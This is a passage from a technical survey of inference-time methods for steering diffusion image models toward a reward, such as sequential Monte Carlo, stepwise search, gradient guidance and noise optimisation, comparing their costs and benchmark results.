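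The loss of diversity is worst when there are few particles. With two, a mistaken early choice discards the only alternative. If the early scores are useless, each resampling copies particles at random, and after four resamplings the chance that two given particles descend from different starting noises is (1 − 1/N)⁴, where N is the number of particles. This chance is 6 percent for two particles, 32 percent for four, 59 percent for eight and 94 percent for 64. Early scores may be close to useless in practice, because the first resampling comes after a fifth of the steps, well before ImageReward could distinguish good images from bad in the test by Xu and colleagues.

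The lack of variety is easy to miss when only the best particle is kept, but a user who wants four different pictures will notice it at once. For the yellow bird and black motorcycle, Kim and colleagues show four SMC images that are almost identical. Adaptive resampling raised diversity on Stable Diffusion 1.5 only from 0.090 to 0.156, while Singhal and colleagues measured 0.31 for independent images from that model. Lowering λ increases diversity but reduces the reward somewhat. On SDXL with the difference potential, lowering λ from 10 to 2 raised diversity from 0.106 to 0.211 and reduced the average GenEval score from 0.603 to 0.586.

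### Twisted proposals

Plain SMC waits for good particles to appear by chance and then copies them. The twisted diffusion sampler (TDS, 2023) makes them more likely to appear. At each step, it shifts the mean of the sampler's random move toward higher reward, by an amount equal to the variance of the move times λ times the reward gradient at the denoised estimate. The potential then needs a correction:

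weight = difference potential × (probability of the move under the base model / probability under the shifted sampler)

Suppose that, in one dimension, the base model's move has a standard deviation of 1 and the gradient shifts its mean by 2. A particle that lands exactly on the new mean has its weight multiplied by e⁻², or about 0.14, because the base model would rarely make that move. With this correction, an inaccurate gradient doesn't change the distribution that SMC approaches with unlimited particles, whereas it can change the distribution produced by gradient guidance without the correction.

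Singhal and colleagues tested gradient proposals on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With four particles, the proposals raised ImageReward from 0.898 to 1.290 but increased the time from 8 to 55 seconds. GenEval, a held-out metric, rose only from about 0.55 to 0.56, which suggests that much of the gain in reward didn't reflect better prompt fidelity. The test didn't include a comparison with plain steering given the same 55 seconds, which is enough time for about 27 particles.

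Better predictions of the final reward can help more than better moves. In a test on ImageNet classes, a classifier gave the right class an average probability of 0.59 for images produced by TDS with four particles. Scoring the partial images with a classifier trained on noisy images, instead of scoring the denoised estimates, raised this to 0.88. A reward model trained on noisy latents, such as DiNa-LRM, might serve the same purpose for human preferences.

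Iterative versions aim to improve the twist itself. They generally run SMC, use the particles to fit a better estimate of the expected future reward, and run it again, so every round requires another set of generations. A trust region limits how far each round may move from the last, which matters when a few particles supply all the data. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies this approach to image and text diffusion. Its target distribution tilts the probability of each full path from noise to output by the reward of the final output.

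### Raising the reward's influence gradually

DAS, short for Diffusion Alignment as Sampling, keeps the twisted proposals of TDS and adds tempering, which means introducing the reward gradually. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, argue that ordinary SMC typically needs thousands of particles, too many for a diffusion model, and that tempering makes a small number workable. DAS multiplies the reward by a factor γ that rises from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image. Apart from the correction for the shifted move, the weight becomes

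exp(λ × (γ_now × current reward − γ_before × previous reward))

The intermediate terms still cancel, and γ ends at 1, so the final target is unchanged. In the worked example, γ = 0.2 at the first resampling would reduce the effective λ from 10 to 2 and raise the effective sample size from 1.7 to 3.1. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025), which uses DAS as a baseline, explains that the schedule reduces the bias from inaccurate reward estimates at high noise. However, poor layouts survive longer and use more of the computation.

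In a toy problem with a mixture of Gaussians, DAS produced samples from every cluster of the target, while fine-tuning missed some clusters and gradient guidance without resampling produced samples with low rewards. For images, Kim, Kim and Park tested an online setting that allows only a limited number of reward queries. DAS improved on the base model by up to 20 percent in this setting, both on the reward used for steering and on rewards it hadn't used.

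### Starting from better noise

Tempering can't supply a good layout if none of the starting noises leads to one. Oh and colleagues argue that with few particles this is the main bottleneck, and that no later reweighting can repair it without an impractical number of particles. The remedy is to tilt the starting noise itself, drawing it with probability proportional to

ordinary noise density × exp(λ × reward of its denoised estimate)

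This has the same aim as the first resampling, but it searches for new noises where resampling can only copy existing ones.

Ψ-Sampler, which Oh and colleagues credit to Yoon and colleagues, does this with a random walk through the space of noises. Each proposal combines part of the current noise, some fresh noise and a push along the reward gradient. With a step size of 0.5, for instance, the current noise is multiplied by 0.78 and the fresh noise by 0.63. The squares of these weights add up to 1, so without the push the result would still be distributed like ordinary noise. The sampler then accepts or rejects the proposal, depending on how probable it is under the tilted distribution. After enough steps, the noises become the starting particles for SMC.

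Like other local searches over noise, the random walk can get stuck. In a task with four objects and four required positions, it may find a noise that places two objects correctly, but nearly all large changes from there lower the reward, so the walk rejects them. Running several independent walks and keeping the best helps only if one of them starts near a good arrangement.

To escape such traps, Oh and colleagues use parallel tempering in a method called PATHS. It runs several walks at different "temperatures", dividing λ by the temperature of each. In one example run, the temperatures are 1, 2, 4 and 8. The hottest walk cares least about the reward and wanders widely, while the coldest samples the intended distribution. Every five steps, the method proposes swapping the noises of neighbouring walks. The noise densities cancel in the acceptance rule, which leaves

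probability of a swap = min(1, exp(λ × (1/T_cold − 1/T_hot) × (hot reward − cold reward)))

With λ = 10 and temperatures of 1 and 2, a hot walk with a reward of 0.9 always swaps with a cold walk at 0.5. If the rewards are reversed, they swap 14 percent of the time. High-reward samples therefore move quickly to the coldest walk, which refines them.

Oh and colleagues report that PATHS consistently outperforms TDS, DAS and Ψ-Sampler at placing objects in specified positions and drawing a specified number of objects, with the largest gains on complex prompts. Every method gets the same number of reward evaluations, so the advantage doesn't come from scoring more candidates. However, PATHS depends on the denoised estimate at pure noise, when that estimate is blurriest. The researchers expect PATHS to work best with recent models that generate an image in a few steps, because those models' first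 estimates are more reliable.

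## Choosing step by step along the denoising path

A stepwise search follows one partial image and compares the states it could move to next, whereas SMC compares separate partial images. Most stepwise methods look only for a path that ends in a high-scoring image, while SMC targets the reward-tilted distribution.

### Trying several next states

In *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced a simple version called SVDD. At every denoising step, it does the following:

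1. Draw M possible next states from the stochastic sampler, all starting from the current partial image.
2. Score the denoised estimate of each one.
3. Continue from one of them and discard the rest.

With unlimited candidates, the finished images would follow the reward-tilted distribution if step 3 picked each state with probability proportional to the exponential of its true expected future reward. But Li and colleagues usually recommend taking the highest-scoring state, which is equivalent to using an infinite λ.

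The SVDD image tests used 20 candidates at each of 50 steps, so one SVDD image takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary ones. Best-of-20 chooses once, so its drift from the base model is at most 2.05 nats. SVDD makes a similar choice 50 times, which raises the limit to about 102 nats. SVDD can therefore produce images, good or bad, that best-of-20 would almost never produce.

How much this helps depends on the reward. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SVDD raised the median aesthetic score from 5.62 to 6.14, barely more than the 6.11 that best-of-N reached with similar computing time. When the reward was how well the image file compresses, SVDD raised the median from −101 to −51, while best-of-N reached only −71. This is probably because every step can remove a little texture and make the file slightly smaller, and these reductions add up. An attractive composition depends more on the early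 steps, when the scores are least reliable.

A learned predictor of the final reward didn't solve this problem. Li and colleagues trained one on complete runs of the model, and with it SVDD reached a median aesthetic score of only 5.70.

SVDD never compares separate images, so it works even for a single image, and a batch doesn't collapse into copies of one picture. But it also can't drop an image with a bad layout. If a partial image already shows a motorcycle with a yellow fuel tank and no bird, SVDD keeps choosing among 20 slightly different versions of that motorcycle.

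### Mixing the noise

Choosing one candidate wastes what the others reveal about the reward. Yeh, Lee and Chen (2025), in *Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons*, use all of them. At each step, they draw several random noises that the sampler could add, score the result of each, and mix the noises with these weights:

weight = tanh((reward − average reward) / τ)

The recommended value of τ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With this setting, rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 give weights of −0.89, −0.44, 0.65 and 0.80. A negative weight reverses the noise, because a small change that lowers the reward will usually raise it when reversed. The method then rescales the mixture to the usual length of random noise and uses it to take the step.

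Mixing noises can work better than choosing the best one because independent noises with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so their useful parts add up. In a simple model where the reward changes linearly with the noise, the best of 16 noises moves 1.77 standard deviations in the direction that raises the reward, while the mixture of all 16 moves nearly 4.

Sampling Demons also avoids the blurry denoised estimate, by completing each candidate image with a deterministic sampler, in 20 steps by default, and scoring the finished picture. This takes much longer, but on Stable Diffusion 1.4 it raised the average aesthetic score from 5.34 to 7.35 in 18 minutes per image, while best-of-N reached 6.32 in the same time. Steering by the aesthetic score alone didn't improve ImageReward, which stayed near zero. When Yeh and colleagues combined four rewards, their images scored higher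 than best-of-N's on all four, including 1.81 against 1.69 on ImageReward.

Rougher completions can give better results when time is short. With five minutes per image, 20-step completions left time for only 16 denoising steps, and the aesthetic score was 6.72. A consistency model, which completes an image in one step, left time for 64 denoising steps, and the score was 7.27.

Since the method needs only scores, the reward can come from a closed model or a person. Yeh and colleagues asked Gemini Pro and GPT-4 Turbo to choose images at each step while playing roles such as a teacher or a journalist. Of the 16 resulting images, 14 scored higher on PickScore than the unsteered ones. One of the researchers also tried to match a photograph of a cat by repeatedly picking the closest of 16 candidates, which received a reward of +1 while the others received −1. Similarity to the photograph, measured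 with an image-recognition network, rose from about 0.6 to 0.71 in the final image. A person can therefore act as the reward, but a single run by a researcher is weak evidence of how well this would work for ordinary users.

### Refining the noise at every step

A search can also spend several rounds improving the noise before it takes a step. Ramesh and Mardani (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, treat each step as a separate problem and solve it with an "ε-greedy" rule:

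1. Draw a random noise as the pivot.
2. Make four candidates. Each has a 40 percent chance of being a fresh random noise and is otherwise a neighbour of the pivot.
3. Score the denoised estimate that each candidate leads to, and make the best candidate the new pivot.
4. After 20 rounds, take the denoising step with the final pivot.

The first test used a model of 64×64 ImageNet pictures, with 18 steps and 1,440 function evaluations per image. The reward was the probability that a classifier gave to the intended class. It averaged 0.38 without search and 0.99 with the ε-greedy rule. Zero-order search, which differs only in never drawing fresh noises after the first pivot, reached 0.63 with the same budget. The occasional random draw therefore accounted for most of the improvement, presumably because it let the search leave a poor neighbourhood.

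The comparison with best-of-N is less informative. The ε-greedy rule tries 80 candidates per step, so its fair rival is best-of-80, but Ramesh and Mardani tested only best-of-4. If scores are normally distributed, the gain from best-of-4 gives a rough estimate for best-of-80. The table applies this to their results on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Reward | One image | Best-of-4 | Best-of-80, estimated | Zero-order | ε-greedy |
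|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.565 | 0.576 | 0.711 |
| Compressibility | 0.631 | 0.685 | 0.757 | 0.728 | 0.805 |
| CLIP similarity to the prompt | 0.246 | 0.267 | 0.297 | 0.269 | 0.297 |

On this estimate, ε-greedy search does much better than best-of-80 at making images brighter, but no better at matching them to the prompt. This fits the SVDD results, since brightness and file size can both change a little at every step. Some of the compressible images had blurred content or a smaller subject, both easy ways to raise the compressibility reward.

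Trying more candidates per step didn't always improve the result. The rule picks whichever denoised estimate looks best now, and with more candidates it is more likely to find one that looks good now but leads to a worse finished image.

### Where to branch

An early branch can lead to a different layout, but the reward model's scores don't yet show which layout is better. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* illustrates this with a simple two-dimensional distribution, where the denoised estimates at the highest noise levels were close to random guesses. Scores become more reliable later in denoising, but by then the branches differ only in detail.

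One compromise is to search hardest in the middle of the denoising path. Ramesh and Mardani found that small changes to the partial image affected the reward most at intermediate noise levels. Refining a good noise also helped most at those levels, while in the first steps a fresh random noise gave the best result in every round. They then ran 20 rounds at noise levels between 0.01 and 1 and a single round elsewhere. This cut the number of function evaluations by more than half and kept the rewards within 0.04 of the original results. The images were small and usually showed one object, so the best range may differ for scenes with several objects.

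Another option is to add noise back to a partly denoised image, so that it branches at a higher noise level than the one where it is scored. Search over paths, from Ma and colleagues, repeats this throughout sampling. It denoises a few images to an intermediate noise level, makes several copies of each, and adds different noise to every copy. It then denoises the copies to a level below where they started, scores them, and keeps the best. For example, an image at noise level 0.6 might go up to 0.7 and then down to 0.5. This works with a deterministic sampler because the variation comes from the added noise. A small amount of noise changes only details, which may be why search over paths scored below best-of-N in most of the tests on FLUX.1-dev.

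*Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) treats denoising as a tree in which each branch is a possible continuation. Its breadth-first search advances many partial images together and is close to SMC. Its depth-first search follows one image until the score falls below a threshold, then goes further back by adding noise and tries again.

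In the text-to-image tests, sampling took 50 steps, and the search checked the image after steps 25, 35 and 45. If the image failed a check, the search went back 25 steps. An image that failed the first check therefore restarted from fresh noise and could get a new layout, while one that failed at step 45 returned to step 20. Once the search had used all its retries, it continued from the best state it had saved.

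On T2I-CompBench, with SSD-1B (a smaller model distilled from SDXL), depth-first search needed as little as half the computation of best-of-N to reach the same score. It also used more computation on difficult prompts without needing them labeled as difficult. Part of the reduction may come from stopping early, since depth-first search ends when an image passes every check, while best-of-N generates all N images even if the first is perfect. The tests also used the benchmark's own scorers to guide the search, so a higher score could partly reflect those scorers' mistakes.

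The same framework allows a local search at each noise level, which repeatedly moves the partial image along the model's score and the reward gradient and adds a little noise. Zhang and colleagues combined local search with tree search to plan routes through mazes. Local search repaired routes that ran into walls, and tree search tried different routes. Together they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time in two large mazes. The text-to-image tests used only tree search because their scorers had no usable gradient.

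### Learning from finished images

Most of these methods discard what they learned from rejected branches. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* keeps every partial image in a growing tree and uses the scores of finished images to correct earlier choices. It repeats four operations:

1. Select: start at the root and move down the tree, favouring branches with high estimated values.
2. Expand: when a state has room for another branch, draw a new next state from it.
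3. Roll out: complete the image from there and add the whole path to the tree.
4. Back up: score the finished image and update the value of every state on its path.

The last operation uses a rule that follows from the definition of expected future reward, here divided by λ to put it on the same scale as the reward:

value of a state = (1/λ) × log(average of exp(λ × value of each next state))

If a state has led to two next states with values of 0.2 and 1.0, its own value is 0.93 at λ = 10 and 0.68 at λ = 1. Strong steering therefore makes the value depend mostly on the best known continuation. An early state gets its value from finished images, so the blurry denoised estimate is not used.

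This method's samples converge to the reward-tilted distribution as the number of rollouts approaches infinity. For users who want one good image, a variant called Diffusion Tree Search selects branches greedily. In text-to-image and text-completion tests, it matched best-of-N with as little as a fifth of the computation. Users can stop it at any time, and more computation keeps improving the value estimates. With few rollouts, however, the estimates for early states are rough because each is based on a handful of finished images.

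Ramesh and Mardani also tested a tree search that used rollouts and a fixed set of four noises at each step. On ImageNet, it reached a class probability of 0.97, slightly below their ε-greedy rule, and used 3,888 function evaluations. The number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of steps because the search runs new rollouts at every step. But unlike the ε-greedy rule, it improved steadily as they added candidates.

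### Making a flow model branch

A stepwise search can't use a flow model's ODE unmodified, because drawing 20 next states would give 20 identical candidates. *Inference-Time Scaling for Flow Models via Stochastic Generation and Rollover Budget Forcing* (2025) solves this problem with three changes, none of which requires training.

The first is to add randomness to each step. With time running from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (a clean image), a step of length Δ becomes

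next x = x − Δ × velocity + Δ × (g²/2) × score + g × √Δ × fresh noise

Here g sets the amount of randomness, and g = 0 gives back the ODE. The score term compensates for the fresh noise. FLUX doesn't output the score, but its velocity determines it:

score = −(x + (1 − t) × velocity) / t

The researchers found that this change alone left the candidates too similar. A flow model mixes image and noise in the proportions 1 − t and t. Many diffusion models instead use a variance-preserving path, where the squares of the two proportions add to 1. At any time between the ends, this path has more noise relative to the image, so the same amount of fresh randomness produces more varied pictures.

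The network can follow the new path because, after rescaling, only the ratio of image to noise matters. For example, a point on the new path might combine 0.6 of the image with 0.8 of the noise. Dividing both by 1.4 gives about 0.43 and 0.57, which matches the original path at t = 0.57. The network's velocity there can then be converted back to the new path. The original path could produce the same variety with suitable time steps and g, so the curved path isn't essential.

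The time steps also favour early branching. The sampler takes only ten steps, and the first five move from time 1 to 0.87, so more of the choices happen before the layout is settled. The researchers say flow models also give clearer denoised estimates than diffusion models, which should make the early scores more useful.

### Carrying unused budget forward

SVDD tries the same number of candidates at every step, although a better one may appear immediately at some steps and only after many attempts at others. Rollover budget forcing, the paper's third change, accepts the first candidate that scores higher than the current state and gives the unused attempts to the next step. If each step has 25 attempts and the fourth succeeds, the next step has 25 + 21 = 46. If none succeeds, the search takes the best candidate it found.

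A test on FLUX used 100 prompts that asked for specific numbers of objects. An object detector counted the objects, and the reward was the negative squared error of the counts. The table shows how often every count was right according to that detector:

| Function evaluations | Best-of-N | Rollover budget forcing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 300 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
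| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.88 |

Generating 100 independent images per prompt instead of 30 raised best-of-N accuracy by only 2 points, so FLUX seldom gets the remaining prompts right by chance. Rollover budget forcing solved most of them. Object counts depend on layout, so this result is better evidence that stepwise search can change an image's content than results on brightness or file size.

However, the detector that measured accuracy also guided the search, so some images may have passed because it miscounted. VQAScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt and was not used to guide the search, rose from 0.756 to 0.777 as the search went from 50 to 1,000 evaluations, while best-of-N stayed at about 0.76. This suggests that the improvement is real but much smaller than the detector's results indicate, though VQAScore may also be poor at detecting a wrong count.

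On 121 complex prompts, with VQAScore as the reward, adding randomness improved every stepwise and SMC method tested, and the variance-preserving path improved them further. The gains also appeared on a held-out version of the score that used a different vision-language model. Rollover budget forcing scored highest on the reward used for steering. With 500 function evaluations, it took almost 15 minutes per image on an RTX A6000 GPU.

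## Guiding with the gradient of the reward

A stepwise search finds a good direction by trying many small changes and scoring each one. If the reward model is a neural network, a single backward pass can compute the direction instead. This direction describes how much the reward would rise or fall if each number in the noisy latent changed slightly. However, a backward pass takes much more time and memory than scoring a change. Early in sampling, the direction is based on a blurry estimate of the image, so it may be wrong for the finished image.

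### Universal guidance

Earlier methods trained a special classifier on noisy images, because an ordinary one gives useless gradients when its input is mostly noise. Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, avoided this training by applying an ordinary network to the denoised estimate. With a latent diffusion model, each sampling step works as follows:

1. Run the diffusion network on x_t to get the denoised estimate.
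2. Decode the estimate into pixels.
3. Score the picture with the reward model.
4. Work backward through the reward model, the decoder and the diffusion network to find the gradient of the reward with respect to x_t.
5. Add λ times this gradient to the model's score, then take an ordinary sampling step.

By Tweedie's formula, step 5 changes the denoised estimate to

guided estimate = denoised estimate + λ × σ_t² × gradient

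For an exact denoiser, the derivative of the denoised estimate with respect to x_t is the covariance of the possible finished images, divided by σ_t². The covariance describes how much those images still differ, and in which directions. The factors of σ_t² cancel, which leaves

guided estimate = denoised estimate + λ × covariance × reward gradient at the estimate

Universal guidance therefore mostly changes the parts of an image that are still uncertain. In the toy example with two "images", a noisy value of 0.5 at σ = 2 leaves a variance of 0.98. With λ = 2 and a reward slope of 0.5, guidance moves the estimate by 0.98, causing the overshoot to 1.11 described earlier. At σ = 0.5, the model gives +1 nearly all the probability, the variance is 0.07, and the same guidance moves the estimate by only 0.07. Once a picture clearly shows a motorcycle and no bird, the gradient can do little to add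 a bird.

Choosing the guidance strength is difficult. Bansal and colleagues found that strong guidance pushed images away from realistic ones faster than the denoiser could correct them. Weaker guidance didn't reliably solve the problem, and for complicated rewards, sometimes no strength gave both a realistic image and a good match. They addressed this by repeating each step. After moving to a lower noise level, the sampler adds fresh noise to return to the previous level, then guides the image again. For guidance with CLIP on Stable Diffusion, they used eight rounds per step, which takes about eight times as much computation as one round.

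A variant called backward guidance improves the clean estimate directly with several gradient steps, then converts the change into a correction for x_t. Each gradient step takes less computation because it skips the diffusion network. But skipping the network also removes the covariance factor, so the steps can alter parts of the image that have little uncertainty left under the model. Backward guidance therefore enforces the constraint more strictly but may make the image less realistic.

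### Changing the text embedding instead

Na, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adaptive Text Embedding for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, leave x_t alone and adjust the text embedding, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model. Their method, DATE, computes the gradient of the same reward with respect to the embedding and makes one change of fixed length ρ:

new embedding = old embedding + ρ × gradient / (length of the gradient)

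The sampler then takes an ordinary step with the new embedding and can reuse it for several steps before the next update.

DATE uses the reward only to change the embedding that the diffusion network takes as input, so every step still follows one of the network's own predictions. Universal guidance adds a vector to the prediction, and the result may not match the network's prediction for any prompt. The fixed length of DATE's update also prevents a steep reward from causing a huge change to the embedding. Na and colleagues show that, for small ρ, the new embedding adds a term to the score that points toward noisy images to which the model assigns higher probability under the new embedding than under the old one.

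The direction of the change matters. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, random changes to the embedding gave an ImageReward of 0.214, compared with 0.213 for a fixed embedding. The best directions also had almost nothing in common between most noise levels, or between images for the same prompt, so a single rewording of the prompt couldn't replace them. Updates in the middle and late steps helped more than early ones, which suggests DATE is better at correcting details than layouts.

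### What guidance gains for its cost

Both methods need a reward with a usable gradient and much more memory than ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling can discard a layer's results once later layers no longer need them, but a backward pass needs the stored results from all three networks. When Kim and colleagues generated four images at once with Stable Diffusion 1.5, memory use rose from 8.9 GiB to 28.2 GiB with universal guidance and 24.7 GiB with DATE. With SDXL, four guided images didn't fit on an A100 GPU, so the team had to generate them one at a time.

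They steered with ImageReward on the GenEval prompts and averaged the scores over four images per prompt. The times are for four images:

| Model | Method | ImageReward | HPS | GenEval | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 100 steps | None | −0.001 | 0.263 | 0.426 | 7 |
| | Universal guidance | 0.326 | 0.236 | 0.355 | 58 |
| | DATE | 0.364 | 0.267 | 0.438 | 33 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 50 steps | None | −0.125 | 0.270 | 0.423 | 4 |
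| | Universal guidance | 0.201 | 0.236 | 0.344 | 30 |
| | DATE | 0.097 | 0.261 | 0.419 | 17 |
| SDXL, 100 steps | None | 0.722 | 0.292 | 0.545 | 42 |
| | Universal guidance | 0.749 | 0.287 | 0.541 | 334 |
| | DATE | 0.960 | 0.294 | 0.570 | 272 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, universal guidance raised the reward it followed but made the images match their prompts less often. DATE avoided most of this damage, but it raised the GenEval score only from 0.426 to 0.438. That gain could be due to chance, because a GenEval score from about 2,200 images has a standard error of up to 1 point. Taking 250 ordinary steps gave 0.430 in 17 seconds. On SDXL, DATE gained 2.5 points, compared with 1.4 for 250 ordinary steps.

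The comparison between the two methods isn't entirely fair. Kim and colleagues chose the strength of universal guidance that gave the highest ImageReward score, but chose DATE's strength so that its CLIP and HPS scores wouldn't fall. They also seem to have left out the repeated steps that Bansal and colleagues used to keep images realistic, since universal guidance took about as long as DATE with one gradient per step. DATE's shorter time in the table comes from updating the embedding only every other step. With an update at every step, it took 59 seconds.

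Gentler guidance harms the images less but also raises the reward less. When Na and colleagues tested universal guidance on 5,000 captions of ordinary photographs, it raised ImageReward from 0.213 to 0.222 without worsening the CLIP score or the Fréchet distance. Steering more strongly with DATE, by updating the embedding at every step instead of a tenth of the steps, raised ImageReward from 0.479 to 1.297 and left the CLIP score at 0.3224. In their tests, DATE helped less on newer models, raising ImageReward by 0.18 on SDXL, 0.04 on Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.01 on FLUX.

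Singhal and colleagues compared gradient guidance with resampling on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Method | GenEval | ImageReward | HPS | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image, no steering | 0.44 | 0.187 | 0.245 | 2.4 |
| One image, gradient guidance | 0.45 | 0.668 | 0.245 | 20 |
| Best of four resampled particles | 0.54 | 0.898 | 0.263 | 8.1 |
| Best of four, resampling and gradients | 0.56 | 1.290 | 0.268 | 55 |

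The four-particle methods benefit from choosing their best image, but a user with 20 seconds could also generate four independent images and choose the best. This takes about 10 seconds, and the chosen images scored 0.524 on GenEval and 0.737 on ImageReward. Gradient guidance was slower than this best-of-4 approach and scored lower, even on the reward whose gradient it followed.

Kim and colleagues measured the same result. Universal guidance took about as long per image as generating eight ordinary images. On the same model and prompts, the best of eight scored 0.948 on ImageReward, compared with 0.326 for universal guidance. DATE took as long as generating four or five ordinary images, and the best of four scored 0.739, about twice DATE's 0.364.

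### Optimising the noise through the whole sampler

One problem with guidance is that it scores an unfinished image. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by generating the complete image, scoring it, and backpropagating through every sampling step to the noise. The method then changes the noise to raise the reward and generates the image again. Each round requires a full generation and a full backward pass. To save memory, the method stores only some results from the forward pass and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. It runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in less than 15 GB of memory.

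One method uses a stochastic sampler and optimises both the starting noise and the fresh noise added at each of the 50 steps. This gives the optimiser about 50 times as many numbers to adjust as a deterministic sampler does, and the reward rises faster. The additional numbers help here because the gradient gives the right direction for each one.

If the reward changed linearly with the starting noise, moving the noise a distance s along the gradient would raise the reward by s standard deviations. The starting noise for Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 numbers and a length of about 128. Moving it by 2.75, or 2 percent of its length, would match the expected gain from best-of-200. Moving it by 10 would raise the reward more than any practical random search could, but would increase the noise's length only from 128 to 128.4. Ordinary noises vary in length by about 0.7, so the moved noise would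 have a normal length even though random sampling would almost never produce it.

Tang and colleagues found that such noise often produces images that no longer fit the prompt. When they optimised the brightness of a picture of a "black duck", the duck was white after 50 rounds. They therefore added a penalty for improbable noise. It divides the noise into m short vectors of k numbers each (usually k = 2) and checks whether their average is close to zero. If the average has length M, the probability of an average at least that long is at most

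2 × exp(−m × M² / (2k))

With 8,192 pairs, a typical average has a length of 0.016. The formula then gives a bound above 1, so there is no penalty. If the optimiser moves the noise a distance of 10, spread evenly over all the numbers, the average has a length of 0.11 and the bound is about 3 in 100 billion. A similar check tests whether the numbers in each pair are uncorrelated and have the right variance. The method repeats both checks with the numbers in random orders and adds the average logarithm of the bounds, times a chosen weight, to the reward. These checks detect regular patterns, but a shift of the same size with irregular signs could pass them.

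In tests on brightness and darkness, the penalty slowed optimisation slightly but kept the animals' colours closer to the prompt. When Tang and colleagues optimised the aesthetic score, the penalty stopped HPS v2 and PickScore from falling. This suggests the penalty prevented some damage, but not that people would prefer the new images.

The increases in the optimised scores were large. On one A800 GPU, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had these results:

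| Method | Time per image | Aesthetic score | HPS v2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2 seconds | 5.37 | 0.278 | 21.11 |
| Best-of-N | 10 minutes | 6.53 | 0.298 | 22.09 |
| Noise optimisation | 1 minute | 5.75 | 0.285 | 21.25 |
| Noise optimisation | 3 minutes | 7.20 | 0.303 | 23.17 |
| Noise optimisation | 5 minutes | 8.59 | 0.324 | 25.13 |

With 20 sampling steps instead of 50, the optimiser reached an aesthetic score of 6.77 within one minute, higher than best-of-N reached in ten minutes. Using fewer steps makes each round faster, so the optimiser can complete more rounds in the same time.

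Noise optimisation can also work with rewards that have no gradient, because the sampler still has one. Tang and colleagues first estimated the reward gradient by adding random noise to the finished image and measuring how the reward changed, then backpropagated that estimate through the sampler. This did badly with the aesthetic predictor, which isn't designed for noisy images. Their better method slightly changes the sampler's noise to generate several similar images, then estimates the reward gradient from the differences in their scores, so every scored image is a normal one. This method improved both the aesthetic score and the compressed file size faster than the alternatives, but it needed many more rounds than optimisation with the true gradient.

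### One-step models

Noise optimisation was at first too slow for ordinary use. DOODL (2023), an early method, took about 20 minutes per image with a 50-step model when Eyring, Karthik and colleagues tested it in *ReNO* (2024). *ReNO* applies the same idea to models trained to generate an image in one step, so the backward pass goes through the diffusion network only once. This also avoids the gradients that can vanish or explode over a long chain of steps. With the same CLIP reward, ReNO took 10 seconds per image and used a quarter of the memory.

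ReNO optimises the starting noise for 50 iterations and keeps the best image it finds. Its reward is a weighted sum of ImageReward, PickScore, HPS v2 and CLIPScore. To keep the noise close to a normal distribution, it adds a term that depends only on the noise's length. This term would barely change with the shift in length from 128 to 128.4. The short run and the combination of rewards probably do more than this term to prevent over-optimisation.

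GenEval scores rose from 0.49 to 0.62 on SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, and from 0.64 to 0.72 on FLUX-schnell, a fast version of FLUX. On FLUX-schnell, accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.79 for object counts but only from 0.18 to 0.21 for positions. Paid online raters preferred the optimised SD-Turbo images to the originals 77 percent of the time. Images for the same prompt also became more varied, perhaps because one-step models start with unusually little variety.

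ReNO raises GenEval scores, but it is not clear that the gradients are responsible. SD-Turbo with ReNO took 20 seconds to reach 0.62. The original Stable Diffusion 2.1 reached the same score with best-of-4 in Singhal and colleagues' test, and resampling four particles took 9 seconds and did slightly better. Eyring and colleagues also found that several quite different models had similar scores after optimisation, and suggest that the reward models were limiting further improvement.

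Later work on noise often doesn't use the gradient. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) treats DOODL and Direct Noise Optimization as examples of the earlier gradient-based approach, and instead searches with evolutionary algorithms, which need only scores. Spectral Evolution Search and Trust-Region Noise Search also need only scores.

### When a gradient is worth the price

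Gradients are most useful when small changes keep raising the reward and the desired result is too rare to find by sampling. The aesthetic score meets both conditions, which is why five minutes of noise optimisation raised it far beyond what best-of-N reached in ten minutes. A mostly flat reward, such as whether a bird is present, fails the first condition. If the model already draws the bird fairly often, generating several images and choosing one with a bird is faster than using gradients and needs no extra memory.

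Gradient guidance is also useful for precise constraints that are hard to put into words. *Guiding Diffusion with Deep Geometric Moments* (2025) steers Stable Diffusion 1.5 toward the visual features of a reference image, and reports that universal guidance worked better than other guidance methods despite taking more computation. It repeats every step ten times. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) uses universal guidance, including backward guidance and repeated steps, to design crystals that satisfy chosen constraints. Independent samples would rarely meet such constraints exactly, but a gradient can show how to correct a structure that nearly meets them.

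Noise optimisation has to backpropagate through every sampling step, so it suits models that need only a few steps. Memory can still be a problem with large models. ReNO needs 15 GB for SD-Turbo but 50 GB for FLUX-schnell. In Na and colleagues' test of DATE with ImageReward, lower numerical precision cut memory use from 61.5 to 30.6 GB and left the score almost unchanged.

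## Guiding with cheap preview samples

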